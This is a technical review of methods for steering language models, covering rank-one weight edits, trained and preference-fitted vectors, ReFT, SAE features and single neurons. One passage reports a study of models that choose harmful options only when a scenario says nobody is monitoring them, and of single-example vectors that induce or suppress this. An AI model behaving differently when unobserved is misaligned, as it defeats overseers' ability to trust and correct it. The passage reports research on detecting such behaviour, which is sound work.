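In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematical ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, without gradient training. Qwen often repeated the same few lines until it ran out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

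Takehi and colleagues present this as a model "natively" editing weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Astra wrote Python programs for this part of the work. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, go further and argue that the edit is a form of activation steering, and the algebra supports this.

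Let n be the list of neuron activations in an MLP, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. The block adds Wn to the residual stream. Now change the weights to

W' = W + v uᵀ

The entry of v uᵀ in row i and column j is vᵢuⱼ. Every column is a multiple of v, which is why people call this a rank-one edit. The block's new output is

W'n = Wn + v(uᵀn) = Wn + (u·n)v

The last term is a steering vector v with strength g = u·n. For example, if n = (2, 1), v = (1, −1), u = (0.5, 0), and W is the identity matrix, then the edited matrix W' has rows (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1), so W'n = (3, 0). Steering gives the same result, since u·n = 1 and (2, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, 0). No step is approximate, so the two edits are equivalent on every input.

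The equivalence also works in reverse. If the steering strength for an MLP's output is linear in n, a researcher can get the same effect by editing W. *Steer2Edit* converts steering vectors into rank-one edits of individual components. CAST's gate can't be built into W because a threshold isn't linear. PSR's gate can't either, but it amounts to one extra neuron with input weights w, bias b, a ReLU activation and output weights αz.

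Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains where Astra got v and u. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference of means, scaled to length one, is v, so this step is the ordinary recipe for contrast pairs. Astra then changed each selected neuron's output vector w_j to

w_j' = w_j − k(v·w_j)v

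which means that u_j = −k(v·w_j). Setting k = 1 removes the part of w_j that lies along v, as projection does for activations. On practice problems, doing this to every neuron in two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and k = 3 gave 48%. The final edit used k = 6 on only the 64 neurons per layer that wrote most strongly along v in looping text, and reached 55%. A random direction reached 12.5%.

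With this choice of u, the strength u·n is −k times the amount the selected neurons were already writing along v. If they write 0.5 towards looping, Astra's edit adds −3, for a total of −2.5. But if they write −0.5, the edit adds +3 and pushes the model towards looping. A linear gate never switches off completely, and its push reverses when its reading changes sign.

Wang and colleagues call u the "sensing vector". They improved the edit further by keeping v fixed and training u instead of using Astra's formula. Barry also optimised u separately, using linear programming. The constraints require the edit to push the model away from looping at tokens deep inside a loop and to push it very little at productive tokens, so this version needs labelled tokens from the model's own output. It changed only an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, but its MATH-500 score in the same test was only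 slightly higher, at 51.7% compared with 50.9%.

The source of v also matters. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. Barry's results are consistent with this, with 47.8% for a direction from real output.

It's less clear that the strength needs to vary. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned small sets of weights in the same Qwen model and found that the training concentrated on channels whose activations hardly change. If n_j is always close to some constant a, then u_j n_j v is always close to the constant vector u_j a v. To confirm this, Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited model and matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, one of Syed's fine-tuned edits scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Syed's scored about 46%,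 Astra's scored 52.1%, and Astra's combined with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2%. The two edits were trained and built differently, so these scores don't isolate the effect of varying the strength.

Astra's edit produced its sixfold math gain on Qwen by removing an obstacle to abilities the model already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the unedited model scores 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode off, which is the default. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

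### A different direction for each input

All the methods so far use one direction per behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, argue that the best direction differs between inputs, and build several for each attention head. Their method starts like Inference-Time Intervention, with labelled examples and probes that select the heads. It then adds three steps:

1. Sort each head's positive activations into two to six clusters, and its negative activations into the same number.
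2. Pair each negative cluster with a positive one, choosing the pairing whose directions agree most with each other.
3. For a new activation, find the nearest cluster of either kind and steer along the direction of its pair.

The edit takes the same form as in Inference-Time Intervention, but uses the chosen direction instead of a fixed one. To preserve more of the original meaning, a second version picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the head's output, rather than using the nearest cluster.

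Suppose a head's negative clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and its positive ones at (0, 2) and (6, 0). Adding the overall difference of means, (1, 1), moves the negative centres to (1, 1) and (5, 1), so neither reaches a positive centre. IDEEA pairs (0, 0) with (0, 2) and (4, 0) with (6, 0), so it moves the first group up and the second right. The other pairing would give two nearly opposite directions.

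On TruthfulQA, IDEEA improved the product of truthfulness and informativeness by an average of 9.9%, and by up to 23.5%, over the best fixed-direction method. Wang and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted the clusters and directions on half the questions and scored answers to the other half. IDEEA has more settings to tune than Inference-Time Intervention, including the number of clusters, so some of the gain may come from the wider search.

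IDEEA needs no gradient training and no labels beyond those for the probes, but it averages fewer examples for each direction, which makes the directions noisier. If it picks the wrong cluster, the input gets a direction meant for different inputs. The pairing rule limits this damage by favouring similar directions, but the more similar they are, the less choosing between them helps. IDEEA also steers every input, so an activation at (0, 1.9), almost exactly on a positive centre, still gets the upward push.

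## What changes when the direction is trained or taken from a dictionary?

Researchers calculate the difference of means from activations alone, without checking what the model writes when they add the vector. They can instead train the vector, adjusting its numbers until the steered model writes the wanted text. They can also pick a vector from a ready-made collection, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the output vectors of the model's own neurons. In both cases, the edit is often still x' = x + c·v.

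### Fitting a vector to text

The simplest training objective is the language-modelling loss, which developers also use to train the model itself. For a prompt x and a wanted response with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, it is

L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; v)

where p is the probability that the steered model gives to each token. A training step runs the model with v added at the chosen layer, computes the loss on the response, and carries the gradient back through the frozen layers above the edit. It then changes v and nothing else:

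v ← v − η∇L(v)

with η as the learning rate.

Suppose the later layers turn an activation h into a probability p = sigmoid(u·h) for the wanted token, where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A training step then adds η(1 − p)u to the steering vector v, where η is the learning rate. If u = (0, 1), h = (1, 0), η = 1 and v starts at zero, one step changes v to (0, 0.5) and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.62. Training moves v along u because the later layers respond to u, regardless of which direction separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

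The amount of data varies widely. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one prompt. It tests them on models that choose harmful options in fictional scenarios, but only when the scenario says nobody is monitoring them. Adding a vector trained on a single monitored prompt induced harmful choices on monitored prompts, and subtracting it suppressed them on unmonitored ones. The models' creators had failed to find such a vector using monitored prompts alone. Training has an advantage here because it can search for a vector that causes a behaviour the model isn't currently showing.

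Training a vector on more data doesn't guarantee that it will work on other kinds of input. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples to make a model imitate a small random neural network that takes integers as input. On new integers, the steered model's answers explained about 39% of the variance in the correct ones. But the vector failed when the inputs were shifted by 0.5, which suggests that it had not captured the network's rule. The task is demanding for a single constant vector added at one token.

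A trained vector also isn't unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that large sets of different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. For a small edit, the change in the output is roughly Jv, where the matrix J holds the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If Jn = 0, then v and v + n steer equally well. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect. Gradient descent starting from zero would never add the 5, but if a random starting vector contained it, training could leave it there. So a vector that steers well may still be a poor match for how the model represents the behaviour.

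### Fitting a vector to preferences

The language-modelling loss rewards a vector for making the wanted response likelier, even if the vector makes the unwanted response likelier by the same amount. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, avoid this with bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO. Each training example has a prompt x, a response y₊ that shows the behaviour and a response y₋ that doesn't. The loss is

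L(v) = −log sigmoid(dβ[Δ(y₊) − Δ(y₋)])

Δ(y) = log p(y | x; d·v) − log p(y | x)

Here Δ(y) is how much steering changes the log-probability of response y, β is a positive constant, and d is +1 or −1, drawn at random at each step. With d = 1 and β = 1, the loss is 0.44 for a vector that raises the log-probability of y₊ by 0.8 and that of y₋ by 0.2. If the vector raised both by 0.8, the loss would be 0.69, the same as with no vector.

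When d = −1, the method subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite preference, so it trains the same vector to work whether added or subtracted. Contrastive activation addition has no such step, and its sycophancy vector worked in only one direction on multiple-choice questions.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reference-free preference steering (RePS), which drops the comparison with the unsteered model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses under steering, so a longer response isn't penalized for its length. RePS also trains the steering both to promote a concept and to suppress it. To suppress a concept with a single vector, it removes the activation's component along that vector instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

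Trained vectors, such as those from BiPO, can keep enough of a behaviour's meaning for someone to recognise it, even if other vectors would have steered equally well. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested a tool that explains a direction through texts, from which a judge must identify the concept. The test used difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts, computed from averages of real activations, and trained BiPO vectors for 119 behaviours. The tool did as well as the strongest existing one on both kinds of vector, although its training had included no steering vectors.

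### Representation fine-tuning and hypernetworks

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, trains an edit that depends on the activation. The main version in *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) is

x' = x + Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

The rows of R are a few directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. Training fits R, W and b together, usually with the language-modelling loss. With a single direction r, the edit becomes

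x' = x + (w·x + b − r·x)r

This replaces the activation's component along r with the trained value w·x + b. In the earlier projection example, r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (3, 1, 2), so the current component is 2.6. If w·x + b is 4, the edit adds 1.4r and gives (3.84, 2.12, 2).

Rank-one ReFT reduces to projection when w and b are zero, and to adding a constant vector, b·r, when w = r. Where it beats a difference of means, the reason could therefore be its more flexible form as well as its training.

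All of these methods need a new training run for each behaviour. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to write the vectors. It takes a description such as "mention the sea" and produces

v = H(description)

A network H can be trained to turn a description of the desired response into a steering vector v. Each training step adds v to the frozen language model's activations, computes the language-modelling loss on a response that fits the description, and backpropagates through v to update the weights of H. After training on thousands of descriptions, H can produce a vector for a new one in a single forward pass. Some versions also give H the user's prompt, so the same description can lead to different vectors for different prompts.

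### The same form with a different estimator

Comparing ReFT-r1 with the difference of means shows what training adds, because both steer by adding a constant vector. ReFT-r1 is a simplified method that trains the one direction it adds. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) quotes scores for both from Concept500, a set of 500 concepts on which a language model grades steered answers from 0 to 2. In Gemma-2-9B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.40 at layer 31, while the difference of means scored 0.32 and 0.16.

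The mean performed best in Im and Li's multiple-choice comparison, but none of the other methods had been fitted to the model's output. The two results are compatible if the mean is a good choice among estimators that use only activations, but training on text works even better.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also judges that vectors fitted by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality, citing a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, and the work on BiPO and RePS. Hewitt's training objective combines the language-modelling loss with a penalty on KL divergence. Without such a penalty, the loss on the wanted responses does not account for damage elsewhere.

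If a difference-of-means vector fails to produce a behaviour, a different constant vector may still work.

Doubling a trained vector's coefficient may do something other than strengthen its effect. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers for four unrelated tasks, each at a different vector length.

Gradients can also supply vectors without any target text. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, by Ayyub and Strand, uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how sensitive a later layer is to changes in an earlier one. Among small edits of a given length to the earlier layer, the top right singular vector of J changes the later layer most. The method finds the leading vectors in about 15 forward passes per pair of layers. The calculation doesn't specify a behaviour, so the researcher has to find out what each vector does.

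### From a dictionary feature to a steering vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations a, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to approximate x:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a function that prevents negative values and sets most entries to zero. Each column dᵢ of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and it can serve as a steering vector. Arad and colleagues raise feature i's activation by s·a_max, where s is the coefficient and a_max is the largest feature activation on the prompt. They then pass the decoder's output to the rest of the model:

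x' = x̂ + s·a_max·dᵢ = x + (x̂ − x) + s·a_max·dᵢ

The middle term is the SAE's reconstruction error. It remains when s = 0, so this version can change the model's output even without steering. Adding s·a_max·dᵢ directly to x avoids this problem, and the added term is then an ordinary constant vector.

A concept may correspond to several features, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes methods that combine them. These methods run contrasting texts through the encoder, select features whose activations differ between the two groups, and build one vector from the selected directions and their average activations. The experiments on Gemma2-2B used 100 to 1,500 features. Because the methods need contrasting texts, they lose one advantage of a dictionary, which is the ability to steer without labelled examples.

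### Why a feature that detects a concept may not produce it

People usually name an SAE feature after the text that activates it, then hope that adding its direction will produce more such text. Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they first found the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes, by applying the model's final scoring step to the direction itself. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. The *output score* measures whether the feature makes the model more likely to write those tokens. They run the model on "In my experience," with and without a large push along the feature, and subtract the unsteered value of

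P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

from the steered one, using the listed token with the highest rank.

In one example, a layer-8 feature that activates on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature at the right strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

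Few of the 6,800 features sampled from Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. This makes sense because many more layers follow an early feature, and they can turn its information about the current word into something quite different. But the output score favours late features, because an early feature could influence the topic of an answer without promoting the particular tokens on its list.

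Removing features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each short text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size did no better than the full set. Part of the gain came from choosing later layers, where the average was already about 0.8. The test is partly circular, since filtering by output score selects features that promote the tokens the test counts.

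Concept500 uses a separate grader and so gives better evidence. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's original SAE scores, but their own SAE steering beat those scores before they removed any features. Filtering then raised their score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Removing features also appears to remove their concepts from the test, while the other methods had to steer for every concept. The output score is useful for choosing among candidate features, but it doesn't help when the dictionary has no good feature to choose.

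The tokens a feature promotes don't always show whether it will steer the model's answer, either. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes three features that all look related to blue and are active when a model answers a question about the colour of a sapphire. The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one feature per group steered the answer, a difference that a trial edit would have revealed. They chose the groups for this property, so the collection doesn't show how common such look-alikes are.

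### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

It is tempting to use a dictionary in the other direction, by feeding an existing steering vector into the encoder and reading off its features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a corrigibility vector made from 340 contrast pairs in Gemma 2 2B. They also fed in a vector of zeros, which should contain no features at all. These were the strongest features they got for the corrigibility vector:

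| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |

Nearly all of the supposed description came from the encoder's bias, b_enc, a constant added to every reading. Ordinary activations are strongly negative along feature 4888, and a bias of about 86 brings the reading back to around zero. Taking a difference of means removes that negative part, along with everything else the two groups share, so the bias has nothing to offset. Multiplying the vector by ten makes it as long as a normal activation but doesn't restore the missing part.

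The other difficulty is that a steering vector can work by reducing a feature, but the encoder can't output negative numbers, so it outputs zero for that feature. Of the features active on the corrigibility examples, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side. The encoder may also activate a different feature in place of the reduced one. Features 14004 and 3517 have a cosine of −0.82, so they point in nearly opposite directions, and moving one unit away from 14004 also moves 0.82 units towards 3517. The steering vector therefore appeared to add feature 3517, although that feature was rarely active on either set of examples.

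Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. The encoder then sees only normal activations, and the differences can be negative. If ā₊ and ā₋ are the average feature activations in the two groups, the vector this gives is

v̂ = W_dec(ā₊ − ā₋)

The decoder's bias cancels, and v̂ is the difference between the average reconstructions. It matches the original steering vector except for the SAE's errors, which now enter once through each average.

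*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small SAE on steering vectors instead of activations. It omits the decoder's bias and doesn't centre the data, so every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the learned directions. This addresses the mismatch between activations and steering vectors. However, the method needs a collection of steering vectors to train on, and the learned features describe only the behaviours in that collection.

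### Single neurons as steering vectors

A language model already contains a large set of directions that nobody has to train separately, the output vectors w_j of its MLP neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, which makes 458,752 such vectors. To steer with one, a researcher uses

x' = x + c·w_j

At the output of the neuron's own layer, this is the same as raising the neuron's activation by c at every edited token.

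In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program reported that their neuron vectors steered about as well as trained methods. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons that matched the target, using three kinds of information: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatically written description of it, and a J-lens reading of its output vector. Choosing neurons this way required no labelled examples of the behaviour.

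Reading the output vector was probably important. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a Llama neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and the automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Arad and colleagues' distinction between input and output applies here too, although neurons are already part of the model and don't have to be found with a dictionary.

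The sign also needs checking. This neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, which adds a positive multiple of −w_j, so steering towards the name with w_j would need a negative coefficient.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Most neurons should therefore make fairly clean steering vectors, although this figure describes neurons that are active in their normal contexts, whereas steering adds the vector in contexts where the neuron would have been inactive. Some behaviours may also have no suitable neuron. When a behaviour depends on several neurons, the researcher has to combine them and choose their relative strengths, which is much of what training would have done.

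### What each source costs

Dictionaries need by far the most preparation. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trained nine sparse autoencoders on 200 million tokens each.

| Source of the vector | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling loss | Wanted responses, from one to tens of thousands | Gradient descent for each behaviour |
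| BiPO or RePS | Pairs of wanted and unwanted responses | Gradient descent on both responses |
| Hypernetwork | Thousands of descriptions with matching responses | One large training run, then a single run per new description |
| Singular vectors of J | Prompts without labels | About 15 forward passes per pair of layers, then a search for what each vector does |
| SAE feature | Hundreds of millions of unlabelled tokens | Training the SAE, then one forward pass per candidate for the output score |
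| Neuron output vector | Texts and descriptions for choosing the neuron | No training, but a search over many neurons |

Adding a vector takes the same amount of computation however the vector was obtained. *On representation steering* puts the extra computation at about 0.0002% for a model with 7 billion parameters. A low-rank adaptor of rank 8 at one layer stores 65,536 numbers, 16 times the 4,096 in a vector, but that is still tiny. Running a full SAE at every token takes more computation, but steering with a feature's direction doesn't require it.

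Many users can also share an SAE once it has been trained. Arad et al. and Mayne et al. both used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, so they only had to find and test the features.

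## Where does each family assume a behaviour lives, and is it right?

A steering method can work only if its edit reaches whatever produces the behaviour, and each family makes a different assumption about where that is. The table lists these assumptions in a form strong enough for an experiment to disprove.

| Family | Assumption | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors | One direction carries the behaviour on all inputs | The difference between positive and negative activations points different ways on different inputs |
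| Probe-placed interventions | A few heads both reveal the behaviour and control it | Editing the heads with the most accurate probes works no better than editing random heads |
| Masks | A few units carry the behaviour, and their size sets its strength | The behaviour depends on many units, or rescaling the chosen few has little effect |
| Gates | The activations show when an input calls for steering | Inputs that need steering look the same to the gate as inputs that don't |
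| Dictionary features | A single learned feature stands for the behaviour and also produces it | Adding the feature's direction doesn't produce the behaviour |

Trained vectors assume the least, because gradient descent needs only some direction that works.

The assumption behind gates is the safest of the five. A gate only has to read the activations, so it doesn't matter if the direction that reveals a behaviour is bad at changing it. CAST's gates separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but they separated categories that were close in meaning less well.

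The dictionary assumption looks weaker. Arad and colleagues found few features that both detected a concept and produced it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, whichever of the four steering methods and five layers Shukla used. Part of this failure may come from the SAE, since Mayne and colleagues showed that an encoder can decompose a steering vector incorrectly even when the relevant features are present.

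### Why masks suit heads and neurons better than the residual stream

The choice of coordinates for the residual stream is largely arbitrary. In a model like Llama, we could replace every residual activation x with Rx, where R is a fixed rotation, and adjust the weight matrices that read from the stream and write to it so that the model gives exactly the same outputs. The rescaling steps don't prevent this, because they depend on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and we can move their per-coordinate factors into the next weight matrix.

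A difference vector doesn't depend on this choice. In the rotated model, the average difference D becomes RD, and

Rx + c·RD = R(x + cD)

so steering the rotated model gives the same edit in the new coordinates. A mask that keeps the K largest entries of D has no such guarantee, because rotation changes which entries are largest.

Suppose x = (1, 2), D = (3, 4), and R turns (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b). Then R turns D into (5, 0) and x into (2.2, 0.4). Adding D to x gives (4, 6) in the original model and (7.2, 0.4) in the rotated one, which are the same point in different coordinates. With K = 1 and δ = 1, SADI doubles the second number in the original model, giving (1, 4). In the rotated model it doubles the first, giving (4.4, 0.4), which is (2.32, 3.76) in the original coordinates. So the same contrast pairs and settings produce two different edits of the same model.

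Trained models often have a few residual coordinates with unusually large values, so the axes aren't completely arbitrary in practice. But nothing in the architecture ties a behaviour to an axis. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features in the residual stream than it has dimensions, but don't do this among the MLP neurons. If so, most features in the stream can't have a coordinate to themselves, which is another reason to doubt that residual coordinates are meaningful.

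For heads and neurons, the architecture fixes the units. Each head has its own attention weights, so we can't blend two heads' outputs and still have the same kind of model. Each neuron has its own non-linear step, such as ReLU, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we apply the rotation above first, (1, −1) becomes (−0.2, −1.4), ReLU turns that into (0, 0), and no later rotation can recover (1, 0). Masks are therefore better motivated for heads and neurons, which fits SADI's weaker results on hidden states.

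The argument also applies inside a head. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, and we could rotate those vectors and undo the rotation in the matrix that carries the output to the residual stream. So the single coordinates that AUSteer picks within a head, its "atomic units", depend on which of many equivalent ways of writing the model we use. They can still be useful, as AUSteer's scores show, if some of them lie close to a good direction. GAPS also depends on the choice of axes, because it handles each coordinate of the residual stream separately.

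A neuron's scale is arbitrary. In Llama's MLPs, we can double a neuron's activation and halve its output vector without changing the model's output. This doubles the neuron's entry in D and may move the neuron into the mask. Multiplying each entry by the length of the neuron's output vector before ranking would remove the effect of scale.

### Do a few neurons carry a behaviour?

A mask also needs its units to have a clear function. The main evidence that neurons do comes from Shone and Dunlap, who found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

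This answers an old objection to neurons, that a single one often activates on several unrelated inputs. That makes it hard to describe when a neuron is active, but it matters less for steering, which depends more on what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

Their evidence gives less support to the idea that only a few neurons matter. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A small mask could still strengthen a behaviour by turning up some of these neurons, but silencing the same few may not remove the behaviour.

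Other work also finds that neurons are reasonable units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that tracing which components produce an output gives as sparse an account with MLP neurons as with SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token in a Qwen model, and its loss on text rose by 2.9%.

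inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that test on 23 models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a token needs fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. These counts cover everything the model does at a token, so a single behaviour could need far fewer. Still, a mask size that works in a small model may be too small in a large one.

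The choice of contrast can also affect which neurons a mask selects. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that related concepts, such as the days of the week, share a core set of neurons and are distinguished by a few exclusive ones. If a researcher contrasts texts about Monday with texts about Tuesday, the core neurons are active in both and largely cancel in D, so the mask selects the exclusive neurons. If the researcher instead contrasts texts about Monday with texts that mention no day, the mask would select the core neurons too.

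### Is a behaviour controllable where it is readable?

Probe-guided methods edit the places where a behaviour is easiest to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared reading and steering on 12 simple tasks, such as giving plurals, antonyms and capital cities, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Nadaf steered the model with function vectors, which represent a task. Each was the average activation on prompts with worked examples of the task minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf read activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activation at an earlier layer. Nadaf counted a task as readable if the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at the best layer, and as steerable if the steered model was right more than 10% of the time.

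Of the 72 combinations of task and model, only 3 were readable but not steerable. Another 10 were steerable but not readable.

The low count of 3 is weaker support for probe-guided methods than it seems, because Nadaf allowed reading and steering to succeed at different layers. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. A researcher who steered at the most readable layer would have intervened more than 20 layers too late.

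The tool used for reading partly explains the 10 steerable but unreadable cases, since a small non-linear classifier could read the answer in 5 of them. Nadaf also took the readings from prompts without examples, where the model may not have known which task to do. A vector could supply the task and leave the model to find the answer. This would also explain why vectors with over 90% accuracy didn't produce sensible answer tokens when Nadaf put them directly through the final scoring step.

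### Is there one direction for each behaviour?

An average difference can hide disagreement between examples. Suppose the positive activation minus the negative one is (2, 0) in half the contrast pairs and (−1, 1) in the other half. Adding the average, (0.5, 0.5), raises the first number, which is the wrong direction for the second half. Consistent with this, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering worked better when the differences in the training set pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were further apart.

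A bigger problem arises if one name covers several behaviours. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the risks a model takes and the risks it says it would take. It measures behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that a losing card may appear. In the other, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. The paper measures self-report with a general personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about risky activities.

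They built directions from four kinds of material:

- instructions for a game, such as "Take maximum risks"
- the model's own choices in a game, with no written description of risk
- descriptions of a person who likes risk
- broad personality profiles that never mention risk

Kocielnik and colleagues added and subtracted each direction in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured the effect. The table gives the median effect as a multiple of the standard deviation for random directions of the same size. They treated anything below 3.5 as no better than chance.

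| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Game instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| Model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

A model steered with a description of a risk-taker described itself as one and then played no differently. Stronger steering didn't change this.

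Game instructions moved both outcomes, but this apparent exception may arise because "flip as many cards as possible" is also an instruction to choose a large number. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for shortcuts of this kind from the steering vectors, only 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for the model's own choices.

The directions for behaviour and for self-report were close to perpendicular. A vector kept 92% to 102% of its effect after the part it shared with the other group was removed. Even the own-choice directions don't capture risk-taking in general, since a direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

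This is a serious problem for the assumption that a behaviour has one direction, at least when its name is as broad as "risk-taking". The recipe for a difference vector always produces a vector, and following it doesn't show whether that vector controls only what the model writes about itself. This problem may also help explain why CAA's refusal vector worked on multiple-choice questions but had almost no effect on written answers.

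Two directions can be perpendicular at the point of the edit without being fully independent. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the comparison directions from the model's activations at every layer, instead of only from the steering vector, the own-choice directions kept 40% of their effect on behaviour. The later computation may therefore overlap more than the vectors do. Alternatively, removing directions at every layer may have damaged the model's ability to answer, which they found to be a real risk for the questionnaires.

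### Hewitt's counterexamples to linearity

The linear representation hypothesis predicts that a larger coefficient gives more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors gives both concepts. In November 2026, Hewitt built a counterexample to each prediction in ordinary language models.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction v together with four coefficients, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards only one task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Adding α₂v, α₃v or α₄v steers it towards a different, unrelated task each time. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained v₁ to steer towards one task and v₂ towards another, while their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers towards an unrelated third.

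It is easy to see how non-linear layers make this possible. Let c be the coefficient, and suppose that the later layers compute

A(c) = ReLU(c) − 2·ReLU(c − 1) + ReLU(c − 2)

B(c) = A(c − 2)

At c = 1, A is 1 and B is 0. At c = 3, A is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and B is 1. The same direction therefore produces task A at one strength and task B at another.

The failure of addition needs only three neurons:

t₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

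t₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

t₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The vector (1, 0) activates only t₁, and (0, 1) activates only t₂. Their sum, (1, 1), activates only t₃. A real model has thousands of neurons in each layer, so gradient descent has many such combinations available.

One objection to these vectors is that the model may never produce anything like them on its own, since Hewitt searched for directions with strange effects. A difference of means at least comes from real activations, and an SAE feature comes from a dictionary that reconstructs them.

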